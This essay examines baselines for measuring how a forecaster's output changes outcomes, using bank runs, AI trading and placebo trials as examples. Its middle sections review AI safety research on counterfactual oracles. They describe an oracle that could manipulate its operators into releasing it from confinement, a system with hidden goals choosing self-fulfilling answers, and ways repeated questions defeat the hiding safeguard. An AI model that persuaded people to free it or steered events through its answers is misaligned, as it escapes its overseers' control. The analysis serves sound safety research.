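Evidence is mixed on whether publishing bank stress test results reduces private research. Heitz and Wheeler's *Bank Stress Test Disclosures, Private Information Production, and Price Informativeness* studied American banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets, which had to publish some results of their own stress tests from 2015 to 2017. It found that publication was associated with a drop of about 5% in the number of analysts following these banks, mainly because experienced analysts left. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner studied the Federal Reserve's tests and found no evidence that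 publishing the results had reduced private research. The two studies concern different tests, so both may be right.

There is better evidence that research increases when a public source disappears. *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* (Chen, Kelly and Wu, 2018) used the same brokerage closures as Balakrishnan and colleagues, but looked at investors' behaviour. It compared 372 companies that had at most five analysts and lost one with 631 similar companies that lost none. The probability that a hedge fund asked a question on an affected company's earnings call rose by 5.2 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 15.4%. Searches of the affected companies' official filings rose by 11.4%, mostly from internet addresses near hedge funds.

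After a company lost an analyst, its share price took longer to reflect earnings news, except where hedge funds had bought unusually heavily. The hedge funds chose those shares themselves, so their research may not have caused the improvement. Other large investors barely changed their behavior, and companies with six or more analysts showed no similar effects. Removing a forecaster seems to lead others to replace the lost research only where the loss is noticeable and they have the skill to do so.

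An AI forecaster can crowd out private information without publishing anything. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models investors who use AI to analyse public records and also have private clues about a company. An investor with better AI learns more from the records and reacts less to her clue, so the share price reflects the clue less. In the model, the precision with which prices reveal new private information falls from 2.47 before investors adopt advanced AI to 2.26 when they first use it, and to 2.07 after they have all retrained their systems on the new prices.

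Real language models showed a similar tendency in 50 test cases. When Shimao gave two of them the same data about a company and a made-up private estimate of its earnings, GPT-6.1 Sol adjusted its forecast about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2.

Without the AI, prices would be more informative for some investors but less informative for others. In another calculation, as AI trading spread, prices became about 13% less informative for investors with advanced tools, but about 36% more informative for those with limited tools, because prices now reflected analysis these investors could not do themselves.

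### Whether to create the forecaster, and whether to publish today

Crowding out can considerably change the results of the bank example. Suppose that if the forecaster did not exist, private analysts would examine the banks and get half of the weak ones repaired before anyone withdrew money. Then 50 of the 1,000 banks would be weak instead of 100. If depositors knew this share but not which banks were weak, a sound bank would fail with probability 2.5% and a weak one with probability 52.5%. The average probability of failure would be 5% rather than 10%.

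The forecaster causes 50 more failures than there would be if the private analysts it displaced were still working, although every report it published was correct. The earlier comparison left out those analysts, so the forecaster seemed to make no difference to the total of 100 failures. The figure of 50 additional failures assumes that its reports do not lead to repairs. If the 50 banks it identified as weak were repaired before their depositors ran, only 50 banks would fail, the same number as with the private analysts.

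This is the right comparison for a legislator deciding whether to create the forecaster, because both worlds are still possible. She should include the replacements people would find and the research they would do without it. Records from before a forecaster existed are the obvious evidence, though they become less useful as the economy changes. If she is instead deciding whether to abolish a forecaster, she also needs to know how quickly others would take over, since the analysts may have found other jobs.

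Once the forecaster has finished a report, it can publish or stay silent, but it cannot choose the world in which it never existed. Depositors are already waiting, and the private analysts have not examined the banks. If the forecaster has found that a bank is sound, the bank's risk of failure is 26.3% if the forecaster stays silent and zero if it publishes. The risk in the first baseline is only 2.5%, so using that baseline here would understate the benefit of publishing.

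The error is just as large for a weak bank. If no forecaster had ever existed, analysts would have had an even chance of getting this bank repaired, and its risk of failure would have been 27.5%. Publishing a report that the bank is weak makes failure certain. Most of the difference of 72.5 percentage points comes from the earlier decision to create the forecaster. Withholding the report now would not repair the bank, and publishing it adds only 23.7 points to the risk compared with choosing to stay silent.

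## A silent forecaster: answers hidden at random

The second baseline keeps the forecaster and the audience's expectations and removes only the forecast. People draw conclusions from silence, so it matters who or what determines when a forecast is withheld. In the simplest case, a random device hides some forecasts regardless of their content. AI safety researchers have studied this case because it offers a way to train an oracle that gains nothing by influencing events.

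### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, want useful answers from an oracle that might be far more intelligent than its users. They assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle from its confinement, and the oracle gets its highest reward by escaping. An oracle that maximises its reward will then always give that answer. If its operators switched it off before anyone read its answer, it would have no motive to manipulate them, but no reason to answer well either.

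Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

1. Users ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle outputs a number o.
2. A chance device occasionally hides the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this event an erasure and write it E.
3. If E does not occur, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read its answer.
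4. If E occurs, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until F is known and gives the oracle a score, S(F, o), for accuracy.

The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if E occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the oracle reports its true expectation of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe that works for any strictly convex function g:

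S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

If g(o) = o², this becomes 2oF − o². If the oracle expects F to be m on average, its expected score is 2om − o², which equals m² − (o − m)² and is highest when o = m.

Only episodes in which E occurs affect the reward. Nobody reads the answer in those episodes, so F cannot depend on it, and E(F|E, o) = E(F|E) for every answer o. The oracle therefore does best by reporting o = E(F|E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The answer that would have freed it earns nothing, because the reward is fixed at zero whenever someone reads an answer.

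The score 2oF − o² equals the more familiar −(F − o)² plus F². Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the oracle has no influence over F², so the two scores reward the same answer. This depends on the answer being hidden. If readers saw the answer and it could change F, the oracle could raise the first score by making F larger.

The design also needs a scoring system that the oracle cannot manipulate, and a question that the system can settle. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment even when the device hides the answer. If doctors would test it only after reading an encouraging answer, the oracle has nothing to learn from.

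In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw the design as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in only one copy. The oracle's reward depends on the other copy, and no chain of arrows leads from the answer to that copy. An ordinary share-price predictor is rewarded based on the same world in which people read its forecasts. If it forecasts that a share will be worthless within a week and traders trust it, the company may go bankrupt, and the predictor then gets full reward for accuracy.

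### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first company earns 25 and the last earns nothing. If people do read it, the company earns 70% of 26 − i plus 60% of the profit the oracle predicted.

The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It received a company's number and predicted the company's profit, and it learned only from episodes in which the device had hidden its answer. Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not in the ones where people read the answer.

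Company 20 has an unread profit of 6, and the trained oracle predicts 6. When investors and customers read this forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. By the same arithmetic, every company earns 30% more than predicted when people read its forecast. Averaged over the 26 companies, the squared error in the read episodes should settle at about 19, however long training continues. The oracle correctly predicts what companies earn when their forecasts are hidden, but the error graph compares those predictions with what companies earn when people read the forecasts.

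The reaction function for company 20 is f(p) = 4.2 + 0.6p, where p is the published forecast. If nobody read a forecast, the company would earn a profit of 6. Publishing the self-consistent forecast of 10.5 would raise the profit by 4.5, making the forecast correct, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Publishing 6 would raise the profit by 1.8. Publishing 3 would leave the profit at 6, so the forecast that has no effect is only half the actual profit, whereas in Chan's formula a forecast equal to the baseline has no effect.

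Some questions have the same answer whether or not people read it. In the experiment, reading the oracle's forecasts raises every profit by the same proportion, so the ranking of the companies stays correct even though the profit figures are no longer accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer remains best after the oracle gives it. They recommend such questions for a second kind of oracle, which picks from a short list of safe answers and whose users always read the answer it picks.

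Other questions fail this test. Suppose users ask which company will make the largest profit, and being named raises a company's profit by 30%. If nobody reads the answer, company 1 comes first with 25. But if the oracle names company 6 and people read the answer, that company's profit rises from 20 to 26, which puts it first. An oracle rewarded for correctly predicting what happens after people read its answer could therefore name any of the first six companies. If the device hides the answer, only company 1 is correct.

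### What chance removes and what it leaves in place

If the device hides each answer with the same probability whatever the facts are, a hidden answer gives no information about the outcome. The same condition makes a forecaster's silence uninformative, but here a coin toss replaces the forecaster's decision. Observing that an answer is hidden is then equivalent to hiding it by intervention, so P(F|E) = P(F|do(hide)), just as random assignment in a drug trial makes the untreated patients comparable with the treated ones.

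The audience has to know, however, when the device has hidden a report. Suppose the bank forecaster keeps its original policy of withholding reports on 5% of sound banks and 50% of weak ones, and a device hides 1% of the remaining reports at random. Depositors who cannot tell withheld reports from hidden ones will think a bank without a report has a 48.5% chance of being weak. A sound bank whose report the device hid then fails with probability 24.3%, whereas it would have failed with probability 5% if depositors had known the report was hidden at random. An oracle trained on these hidden episodes would learn the 24.3%.

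An audience that fully understands the device still knows that a forecaster exists. Hiding one report at random does not bring back the private analysts whom the forecaster displaced in the earlier crowding-out example, so the average failure rate stays at 10%, twice what it would be with no forecaster.

The audience also expected an answer. A lender may have put off a decision until the forecast came out, and will now decide late or in a hurry. If the device hides only one answer in a thousand, a missing answer may itself be news. Operators could make missing answers more familiar by hiding more of them, but then users would get fewer answers.

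The operators face a similar trade-off in training. If the device hides 1% of answers, they need about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training examples, and must wait for each hidden question to resolve. Hudson and Treutlein accept that this is slow and expensive and wastes information from all the other episodes. Using records from before the oracle existed would cost less. But unlike those records, hidden episodes come from situations in which people actually consult the oracle and its answer would normally have affected events.

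The device must also not put anything in place of a hidden answer. If it replaced the forecast for company 20 with a zero, and investors took the zero for a forecast, the company would earn 4.2 instead of 6, and the oracle would learn to answer 4.2.

### When someone asks again

People who don't get an answer will often try to get it another way. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to put the same question to a second oracle after the device has hidden the first one's answer. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second answers are hidden. The users want to know E(F|E₁, E₂), the expected outcome if neither answer reaches anyone. But the first oracle's reward trains it to predict E(F|E₁), and in most episodes where E₁ occurs, people go on to read the second answer.

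For company 20, suppose users turn to a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is missing, and give up if the second one's answer is missing too. The second oracle answers 6. Since users usually read that answer, the company usually earns 7.8, and the first oracle learns to answer about 7.8. This figure includes the effect of a forecast, which the first oracle's designers set out to exclude.

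A user can cause the same problem with only one oracle by rephrasing the question. Hudson and Treutlein expect this to happen in practice, because operators will want answers to all their questions and will ask the important ones repeatedly. The training data for a hidden answer then comes from a world where people did see the oracle's forecast on that topic. They add that the questions can be about different things. If the device hides the forecast for a car maker's profit, for instance, investors may still infer it from the published forecast for its engine supplier.

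We can calculate how far the answer for company 20 moves. Let r be the share of hidden episodes in which users ask again and read the reply, and suppose that the oracle gives the same number p each time. The average profit in hidden episodes is then (1 − r) × 6 + r × (4.2 + 0.6p). Training pushes p towards this average, so it settles where the two are equal:

p = (6 − 1.8r) / (1 − 0.6r).

| Hidden episodes in which an answer still reaches people | Answer the oracle learns |
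|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 |
| 10% | 6.19 |
| 50% | 7.29 |
| 90% | 9.52 |
| 100% | 10.50 |

A few repeated questions do little harm here, but if users always ask again, the oracle learns the self-consistent forecast of 10.5, as it would without the device. Any r above zero also lets the oracle's answer affect the profit on which the automatic system scores it, which again gives a score-maximising oracle a reason to influence events. In the twin network of Everitt and colleagues, repeated questions add an arrow from the answer to the world where nobody was supposed to read it.

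The table also applies to two separate oracles, like the pair Hudson and Treutlein imagine forecasting semiconductor prices. Suppose each has its own device that hides 10% of its answers, and people react to either forecast as they would to both. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, people can still read the second's 90% of the time, so r is 90% and both forecasts drift to 9.52. If the devices hide only 1% of answers, r rises to 99% and the forecasts settle at about 10.39. Although each oracle meets the design's requirements, together they reach nearly the forecast the design was meant to avoid.

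One remedy is for all the oracles to share a device that hides either all their answers to a question or none. Without a shared device, two oracles that each hide 1% of their answers are both silent on only one question in 10,000, and five oracles are almost never all silent. But rival companies would have to agree on the device and recognise when they were asking the same question.

Within a single oracle, the operators can hide related questions as a group. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this by adding up the scores for several questions in the same hiding event:

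reward = I × [S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)].

This works for questions the operators think of in advance. A user can still get an answer to a related question the next day, unless the device also hides such answers until the original question has resolved.

### Comparing predictions with and without hiding

Armstrong later recast the design so that it needs no reward. The oracle reads a series of past observations and predicts the next one. When the device hides a prediction, it adds a special marker to the series. The operators always ask for the prediction that would be best if the marker came next, even when they intend to read the prediction. As long as no information leaks, the observation after a marker has the same probability whatever the oracle predicted.

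The marker lets the operators compare two predictions, one made on the assumption that the answer stays hidden and an ordinary one made without that assumption. Armstrong suggests that the gap between them shows how manipulative a prediction could be.

For company 20, the prediction with the marker is 6. If the ordinary prediction is self-consistent, it is 10.5, and the gap of 4.5 is the effect of publishing 10.5. A counterfactual oracle publishes 6 instead, which raises the profit by only 1.8. To measure a forecast's influence, the operators have to predict what happens after people read that forecast, then subtract the prediction for a hidden one.

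Hiding a forecast may also change behaviour, and the gap between the read and hidden cases then includes that change. Suppose company 20 would earn 7 if nobody had asked the oracle about it, but earns only 6 when investors are promised a forecast and do not get one, because they become cautious. If investors read a forecast of 6, the company still earns 7.8. The effect of reading the forecast rather than having it hidden is therefore 1.8. Of this, 1.0 is the harm avoided by not disappointing investors, and 0.8 is the gain over the case where they expected no forecast. Both comparisons are correct, but it would be a mistake to call the whole 1.8 manipulation.

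An experimenter could separate the two parts by assigning companies at random to three groups. In the first, she lets people read the forecast. In the second, she promises a forecast but has the device hide it. In the third, she never asks the oracle. If the second and third groups do equally well, hiding has no effect of its own. The third group would still be in a world with an oracle, so its results would not show what happens where none exists.

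The gap is also a poor measure of manipulation in the everyday sense, because useful information changes outcomes too. A true warning that leads engineers to repair a bridge produces a large gap between the prediction that is read and the one that is hidden. The gap can also be small even when a prediction has a lot of influence, if readers react in opposite directions.

### Hiding the answer only in a hypothetical world

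Operators would lose fewer answers if the oracle could simulate its answers being hidden, instead of operators actually hiding them. Holtman (2021) designs such an oracle in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. It learns about the real world, where people read its answers, but it chooses the answer that would be most accurate in a separate planning world, where the same people see a blank screen.

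The blank screen never appears in reality, so the oracle has no direct evidence of how people respond to it. Holtman suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. An answer about the weather reveals as little about company 20 as a blank screen does, so what happened to company 20 afterwards could replace the missing data.

The stand-in is good evidence about people who have no forecast for company 20. It is weaker evidence about people who asked for one and saw a blank screen, because those who asked about the weather got what they wanted. In the example above, where investors become cautious when a promised forecast doesn't arrive, the profit would be 7 in the weather episodes but 6 after a real blank screen. Holtman's method may therefore predict a world where nobody asked, even though the planning world is one where somebody asked and got nothing.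 Holtman also repeats the warning about second oracles, since people in the planning world may routinely consult one when the screen is blank.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. Its users could similarly ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that the answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. The assumption can be false as long as it is consistent. The system would learn from a fixed dataset and would not need hidden episodes.

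The paper explains why the condition must be possible. The probability of an event given some condition is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, which has no definite value, so every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. A system with hidden goals could then pick whichever answer would influence events in the way it preferred, including a self-fulfilling one.

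A careless user could create an impossible condition without noticing. She might stipulate that the output was deleted before anyone saw it, but mention elsewhere in the question that the bank's directors met to discuss that output. The proposal is to reject questions whose premise is impossible or extremely unlikely. Separately, a second copy of the system could estimate whether showing people the first copy's answer would do harm, without altering that answer. Random hiding avoids impossible conditions for the questions it covers, because a device that hides 1% of answers makes the condition true 1% of the time.

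Consistency does not settle which world the question describes. As with the website fault described earlier, a sound bank's risk of failure after a deletion is 5% if depositors know that the deletion was automatic and 26.3% if they think the forecaster is hiding something. The Scientist AI is supposed to average over plausible possibilities. If it assigns these two equal probability, its answer will be 15.7%, which is well defined but is not the probability of failure in either world.

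*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts less weight on imagined deletion than earlier work on the Scientist AI did. The predictor forecasts the effects of its own published outputs, and the protection is meant to come from training that never rewards a prediction for its consequences. Separate code withholds a prediction if publishing it would raise the odds of harm too far above the odds after an abstention. The comparison is again with a silent forecaster, but the silence now depends on what the system predicted, so readers who understand the rule can learn something from the silence.

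### Heitzig's objection

Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that questions that assume the answer will go unread are about the wrong world. Someone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the answer, and once she has read it, the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what she believes, the answer describes a situation she knew from the start she would not be in.

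His example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. With his numbers, the probability of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no information. If it announces 0.4, the answer discourages the founder and her investors, which lowers the probability to about 0.31. The founder is therefore too optimistic if she relies on the announced figure.

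Heitzig would ask instead what will happen once people have read the answer. But in his example, announcements of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all come true, so an oracle that picks one of them is deciding the company's future. He proposes that it report a set of probabilities, selected by a fixed rule that leaves it no choice.

The best reason to ask for a forecast that nobody reads is also that a published one can have several self-consistent answers. An unread forecast can't affect the outcome, so its definition isn't circular. The startup has three self-consistent forecasts but only one probability of success when the forecast stays hidden. An unread forecast can be correct even when no published one can. In the earlier example, a regulator rescues a bank whenever the published probability of failure is at least 0.5, and no published forecast was correct. If the regulator stays out when it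 sees no forecast, the bank fails with probability 0.9, and a counterfactual oracle can give that as its answer.

The regulator would read the 0.9 and rescue the bank, which would then fail with probability 0.1. The answer is badly wrong as a prediction of what happens next, but it is the one the regulator needed. Holtman points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks generally want self-defeating predictions. The regulator can also accept the answer without believing a false premise. The 0.9 is the probability that the bank would fail if nobody read the answer, and that remains true after somebody has read it. Similarly, a patient who decides to have an operation can still believe what the surgeon told her would happen if she refused it.

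An investor in company 20, by contrast, wants to know what the company will earn, but the oracle has told her what it would have earned if the forecast had not been published. If she knows the reaction function, she can convert the 6 into 7.8. But if all the investors do this and act on 7.8 as they would on a published forecast of 7.8, the profit rises to 8.88, and they have to correct their figure again. Hiding the answer removes the circularity from the oracle's task, but the readers then have to deal with it. Heitzig is right that this leaves them without the forecast many of them wanted.

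His objection therefore concerns what people should ask an oracle when they want to know the future. It does not count against using the hidden answer as a baseline, because a baseline is meant to describe what did not happen. Measuring how much the forecast changed company 20's profit requires both the 7.8 it earned and the 6 it would have earned if the answer had been hidden.

### The effect of reading

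Subtracting the outcome when the forecast is hidden from the outcome when it is read gives the effect of reading a forecast in a world that already has a forecaster. For company 20, this effect is 1.8. Total profits across all 26 companies are 325 if the device hides every forecast and 422.5 if people read them all, provided that investors respond to 26 hidden forecasts as calmly as to one. Operators can use this comparison to check whether their oracle's answers affect events, and they can collect the data while it is running.

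A government deciding whether to allow the oracle at all cannot use the difference of 97.5 in the same way, because both totals come from a world in which the oracle may already have displaced other research. The difference could be the same whether the oracle's existence had helped these companies or harmed them.

The comparison also depends on the device continuing to decide whether a forecast is withheld. Suppose the operators read the forecast for company 20 and withhold it themselves because they think it would cause trouble. Investors who learn that the operators chose to withhold it have a reason to ask what it contained, and the company may no longer earn 6.

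## Third and fourth baselines: a meaningless output and the prior consensus

The first two baselines remove either the forecaster or its forecast, while the other two replace the forecast with something else. In the third, the forecaster publishes an output unrelated to the outcome. In the fourth, it repeats what people already believed, or we assume that they went on believing it. If the forecaster publishes a substitute on the expected day, people have no missing forecast to interpret, but they may react to the substitute.

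### Noise that people recognise

Suppose the bank forecaster announces that it will publish random strings of letters instead of its reports. Depositors learn nothing about any bank, so they still estimate a 10% chance that a given bank is weak. Under the earlier rule, in which a bank's risk of failure depends equally on its condition and on depositors' belief that it is weak, sound banks fail 5% of the time and weak ones 55%. The figures are the same when depositors know that a chance device has hidden a report.

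The decision to publish noise must be random too. Suppose the forecaster publishes meaningless letters about 5% of sound banks and 50% of weak ones, and real reports about the rest. Depositors who know this should react to the letters as they would to silence under the same policy, and raise their estimate of the chance that such a bank is weak to 52.6%.

Even noise that depositors know is random could set off a run, as a sunspot can. If a lottery machine picks the word "weak" for a bank, a depositor who knows the word was picked at random may still wonder whether others will treat it as a cue to withdraw. A meaningless string of letters is less likely to become such a cue, so it makes a better baseline.

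### Noise that people believe

The results change if depositors mistake the noise for a real report. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin for each bank, publishes "weak" for heads and "sound" for tails, and depositors fully believe each report. After "weak", a sound bank fails half the time and a weak one always fails, so the average failure rate is 55%. After "sound", a sound bank never fails and a weak one fails half the time, so the average is 5%. Since the coin produces each report equally often, 30% of banks fail overall, three times as many as with no forecaster.

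The forecaster could avoid this increase by calling only 10% of banks weak, again at random. The failure rates would still be 55% for banks called weak and 5% for the rest, but the average would be 10%. In general, if the forecaster calls a share w of the banks weak, the average failure rate is 0.05 + 0.5w.

| What depositors receive | Failure of a sound bank | Failure of a weak bank | Average failure |
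|---|---|---|---|
| Noise they recognise | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Believed noise, "weak" half the time | 25% | 75% | 30% |
| Believed noise, "weak" 10% of the time | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| A correct report on every bank | 0% | 100% | 10% |

Correct reports prevent 200 failures per 1,000 banks compared with the coin tosses, but none compared with calling 10% of banks weak at random. So to use "a meaningless output" as a baseline, we have to say how often the forecaster would publish each message.

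It makes sense to match the noise to the real reports, so that both rate 10% of banks as weak. Both then frighten depositors equally often and differ only in whether they rate the right banks as weak, so the comparison isolates the effect of the forecast's accuracy. On average, 100 out of 1,000 banks fail in either case, but 45 of those are sound with matched noise and none are with correct reports.

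Matched noise is also harder to detect. Depositors who think one bank in ten is weak would soon doubt a forecaster that called half of all banks weak. But if it calls one in ten weak at random, those banks fail 11 times as often as the ones it calls sound, so its record looks good. To discover the deception, depositors would have to inspect the banks' loans or know that real warnings are always followed by failure.

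### Placebos and untreated patients

Medical researchers also use two baselines, a placebo and no treatment. A placebo, such as a sugar pill, resembles the real treatment but lacks its essential component. Researchers compare a drug with a placebo to find the effect of the drug's ingredient, and a placebo with no treatment to find the effect of the ritual of being treated. A meaningless forecast that people believe is like a placebo because it resembles a real forecast but lacks accuracy.

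Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2010) explain in *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions* that patients who get better after taking a placebo might have recovered anyway, though such recoveries were largely why doctors long thought placebos were powerful. People also tend to enter trials when their symptoms are unusually bad, and extreme measurements are usually followed by more ordinary ones. The review therefore included only trials that randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to no treatment. It had results from 202 trials covering 60 conditions.

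They found no important effects in general. Placebos modestly improved some outcomes that patients reported, especially pain and nausea, though the researchers could not rule out that patients overstated their improvement. The average effect on pain was 0.28 standard deviations, but it varied widely even among the better trials, from 0.68 in four German acupuncture trials to 0.13 in three others.

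The choice between these two baselines may matter more for forecasts than for most medical treatments. A drug can act on the body regardless of what the patient believes, but a forecast of a bank's failure affects the bank only if people read it and change what they do. Depositors who believe a false report are as frightened as they would be by a true one.

Some clinical trials compare active treatment, placebo and no treatment. Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, used 37 of them to separate the effects of natural recovery, placebo and active treatment. An experimenter could similarly assign banks at random to receive a correct report, matched noise or no report. If depositors did not expect a report on the third group, she could measure the effect of an authoritative statement separately from the effect of its accuracy.

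### The ethics of believed noise

Such an experiment would be hard to justify with real banks. Publishing "weak" about a sound bank raises its risk of failure from 5% to 50%. If the forecaster published matched noise about 1,000 banks, it would label an average of 90 sound ones weak, and 45 of those would fail. Total failures would be no higher than with no forecaster, but the owners of those 45 banks could still object, because correct reports would have saved most of the banks.

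Doctors face a similar objection when they give patients placebos. *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?* (Howick, Friedemann and colleagues, 2013) reports that they do so widely, "in spite of ethical restrictions". Researchers can address this in trials by telling patients that they may receive a placebo and asking for their consent. But Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche found larger placebo effects in trials that did not tell patients this and instead described the placebo as one of two active treatments. Telling patients the truth may therefore change the effect researchers want to measure.

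The bank example has the same difficulty. Suppose depositors agree to a trial in which half the reports are real and half are matched noise, and they can't tell which is which. After reading "weak", they should put the probability of weakness at 55% instead of 100%. A weak bank with a real report then fails 77.5% of the time, whereas it would certainly fail if depositors fully trusted the report. The experimenter has deceived nobody, but she has measured the influence of a forecaster that people only half trust. To measure the influence of a fully trusted one, she would have to extrapolate or use a game with small stakes.

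### Assuming the consensus and publishing it

A researcher can use the prior consensus as a baseline without deceiving anyone, by estimating what would have happened if people had acted on their earlier beliefs. For the banks, she would assume that depositors still put the chance of weakness at 10%. Comparing this estimate with what actually happened shows how much the forecast changed the outcome by changing people's minds. If everyone was already certain that a bank was weak, a report confirming it had no effect by this measure.

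A researcher needs to know how beliefs varied as well as their average. Suppose half of a bank's depositors think there is a 2% chance that it is weak and the other half think there is an 18% chance. The average is 10%. If depositors withdraw their money when their estimate exceeds 15%, half of them will withdraw, but a researcher who knew only the average would expect nobody to.

Publishing the consensus is a different baseline from assuming it. If the forecaster announces a 10% chance and these depositors all accept it, the pessimists no longer withdraw, and a partial run is stopped even though the announced figure is only the average of what people already thought.

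Repetition can have an effect even when everyone starts with the same estimate. Suppose depositors put the chance that a bank is weak at 10% because 2 of the 20 similar banks they know of were weak. A capable forecaster has examined another 180 and found 18 weak ones, so it also publishes 10%. The depositors' estimate stays the same, but it is now based on 200 banks. If five more similar banks then turn out to be weak, depositors who had not read the forecast would raise their estimate to 7 in 25, or 28%, while those who had read it would raise theirs to only 25 in 205, or about 12%.

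Depositors who know that the forecaster copied their own figure have no reason to become more confident in it. But if they think the forecaster reached the figure independently, they will treat the agreement as evidence. A forecaster that secretly copies the consensus therefore misleads its readers about how much evidence there is, even when the figure is right.

### A simpler oracle in place of the real one

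Hudson and Treutlein would replace the missing oracle with a simpler one, which provides a baseline of this kind. The simpler oracle gives a fixed set of probabilities, and the real oracle predicts what would happen if people read them, which they call predicting "one layer in". The real oracle's answer has no effect on the imagined world, so the question has a single correct answer and the oracle cannot search for a self-fulfilling one. That world also stays close to ours, because people in it still have an oracle to consult.

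In the opening bank example, the reaction function is 0.2 + 0.6p and the probability of failure without a forecast is 0.3. If a simpler oracle outputs 0.3, the real one again predicts 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. Depositors react so strongly to an official forecast that publishing 0.3 raises the probability of failure by eight percentage points.

Hudson and Treutlein leave open which probabilities the simpler oracle should give. They warn that letting the real oracle influence the choice would be risky, but expect specifying a model could be quite easy. Explaining why one model is the right one is harder. The real oracle should predict 0.2 if the simpler one outputs 0, and 0.8 if it outputs 1. In the earlier example of the regulator who rescues a bank when the published probability reaches 0.5, changing the simpler oracle's output from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the correct prediction from 0.9 to 0.1.

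The choice is easier when a new forecaster is replacing an old one. Suppose depositors would otherwise read an older system's forecast of 0.3, which leads to a failure probability of 0.38. If the new oracle publishes 0.38 instead, the failure probability rises to 0.428. A regulator choosing between the two systems would want to know the effect of replacing the older forecast with the new one, which here is an increase of 4.8 percentage points.

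### When everyone learns that everyone knows

A public statement can also change what people do by telling them what other people have read. In the model that Morris and Shin (2002) present in *Social Value of Public Information*, each person wants to act according to the facts but also wants to act like everyone else. She has private evidence x and sees a public report y. Write β and α for the precision of each, which is higher when errors are smaller, and r for the weight she puts on matching others. In equilibrium, she chooses

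[αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)].

If r is 0, she weights the two sources by their precision alone. If they are equally precise and r is 0.8, she gives the public report a weight of 83%, although it warrants only 50% as evidence about the facts. Morris and Shin call this overreaction, but it can be rational, because the report is a better guide than her private evidence to what others will do. They have read the report too and have not seen her evidence.

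The same formula shows how publication can matter even when nobody learns anything new about the facts. Suppose depositors are deciding what share of their savings to withdraw. Their private evidence points to 20% on average, and each has also read a confidential report that recommends 40% and is as reliable as her private evidence. Each thinks she is the report's only reader, so she gives the two equal weight, and withdrawals average 30%. Then a newspaper prints the report. The depositors learn nothing new about the bank, only that the others have read the same report. With r at 0.8, average withdrawals rise to about 37%.

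Publishing a consensus could have this effect if people did not realise how widely others shared it. If the consensus is a public market price, people already know what others have seen, so repeating it should have less effect. The direction of the effect also depends on whether people want to act alike. Morris and Shin show that people who want to avoid each other's choices rely more on their private evidence, as drivers looking for an empty road might.

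This extra influence need not be harmful. Morris and Shin argue that more precise public information can leave people worse off, but under their formula this can happen only when the public report is less than one-eighth as precise as the private evidence. The economist Lars Svensson replied in a paper whose title ends *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*.

### Central-bank projections built on market expectations

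Some central banks already build forecasts on a consensus. To predict inflation, a central bank has to assume a path for its own interest rates. Witmer and Jain (2026) explain in *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy* that the European Central Bank, the Reserve Bank of Australia and the Bank of England use the path that financial markets expect. The resulting projection describes the economy if the bank does what traders think it will do.

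Readers can use the projection to work out where the bank disagrees with the market. Suppose the inflation target is 2% and traders expect interest rates to reach 4%. Assuming the same rates, the bank projects inflation of 2.25% in three years. Because this is above the target, it suggests the bank would want higher rates than traders expect. If traders conclude that rates will reach 4.5%, and this increase would bring inflation down to 2%, the original projection is out of date as soon as they have understood it. Witmer and Jain doubt that markets or the public would always follow this reasoning.

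Taylor (2026), who helps set interest rates at the Bank of England, describes the difficulty in *Central reservations*. Readers had to go back and forth between what the market's path for interest rates implied for inflation and how the Bank might depart from that path. He calls this "a convoluted fixed-point problem at the best of times". The Bank sometimes used judgment to adjust its projections so that they would send a suitable signal about future rates.

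Taylor also warns against treating the market path as a forecast. The path includes a premium investors demand for bearing risk, and in recent years it has been higher than the rates participants in the Bank's survey thought most likely. A researcher who used it as the prior consensus would overstate the rates people expected.

The expectations may also already reflect the bank's influence. Suppose traders guess the bank's view a week before publication, and the expected rate rises from 4% to 4.5%. The bank then uses this new path to project inflation of exactly 2%, and prices do not move on the day. The projection had no effect when measured against the consensus just before publication. But if traders moved only because they expected the projection, the projection raised the expected rate by half a percentage point.

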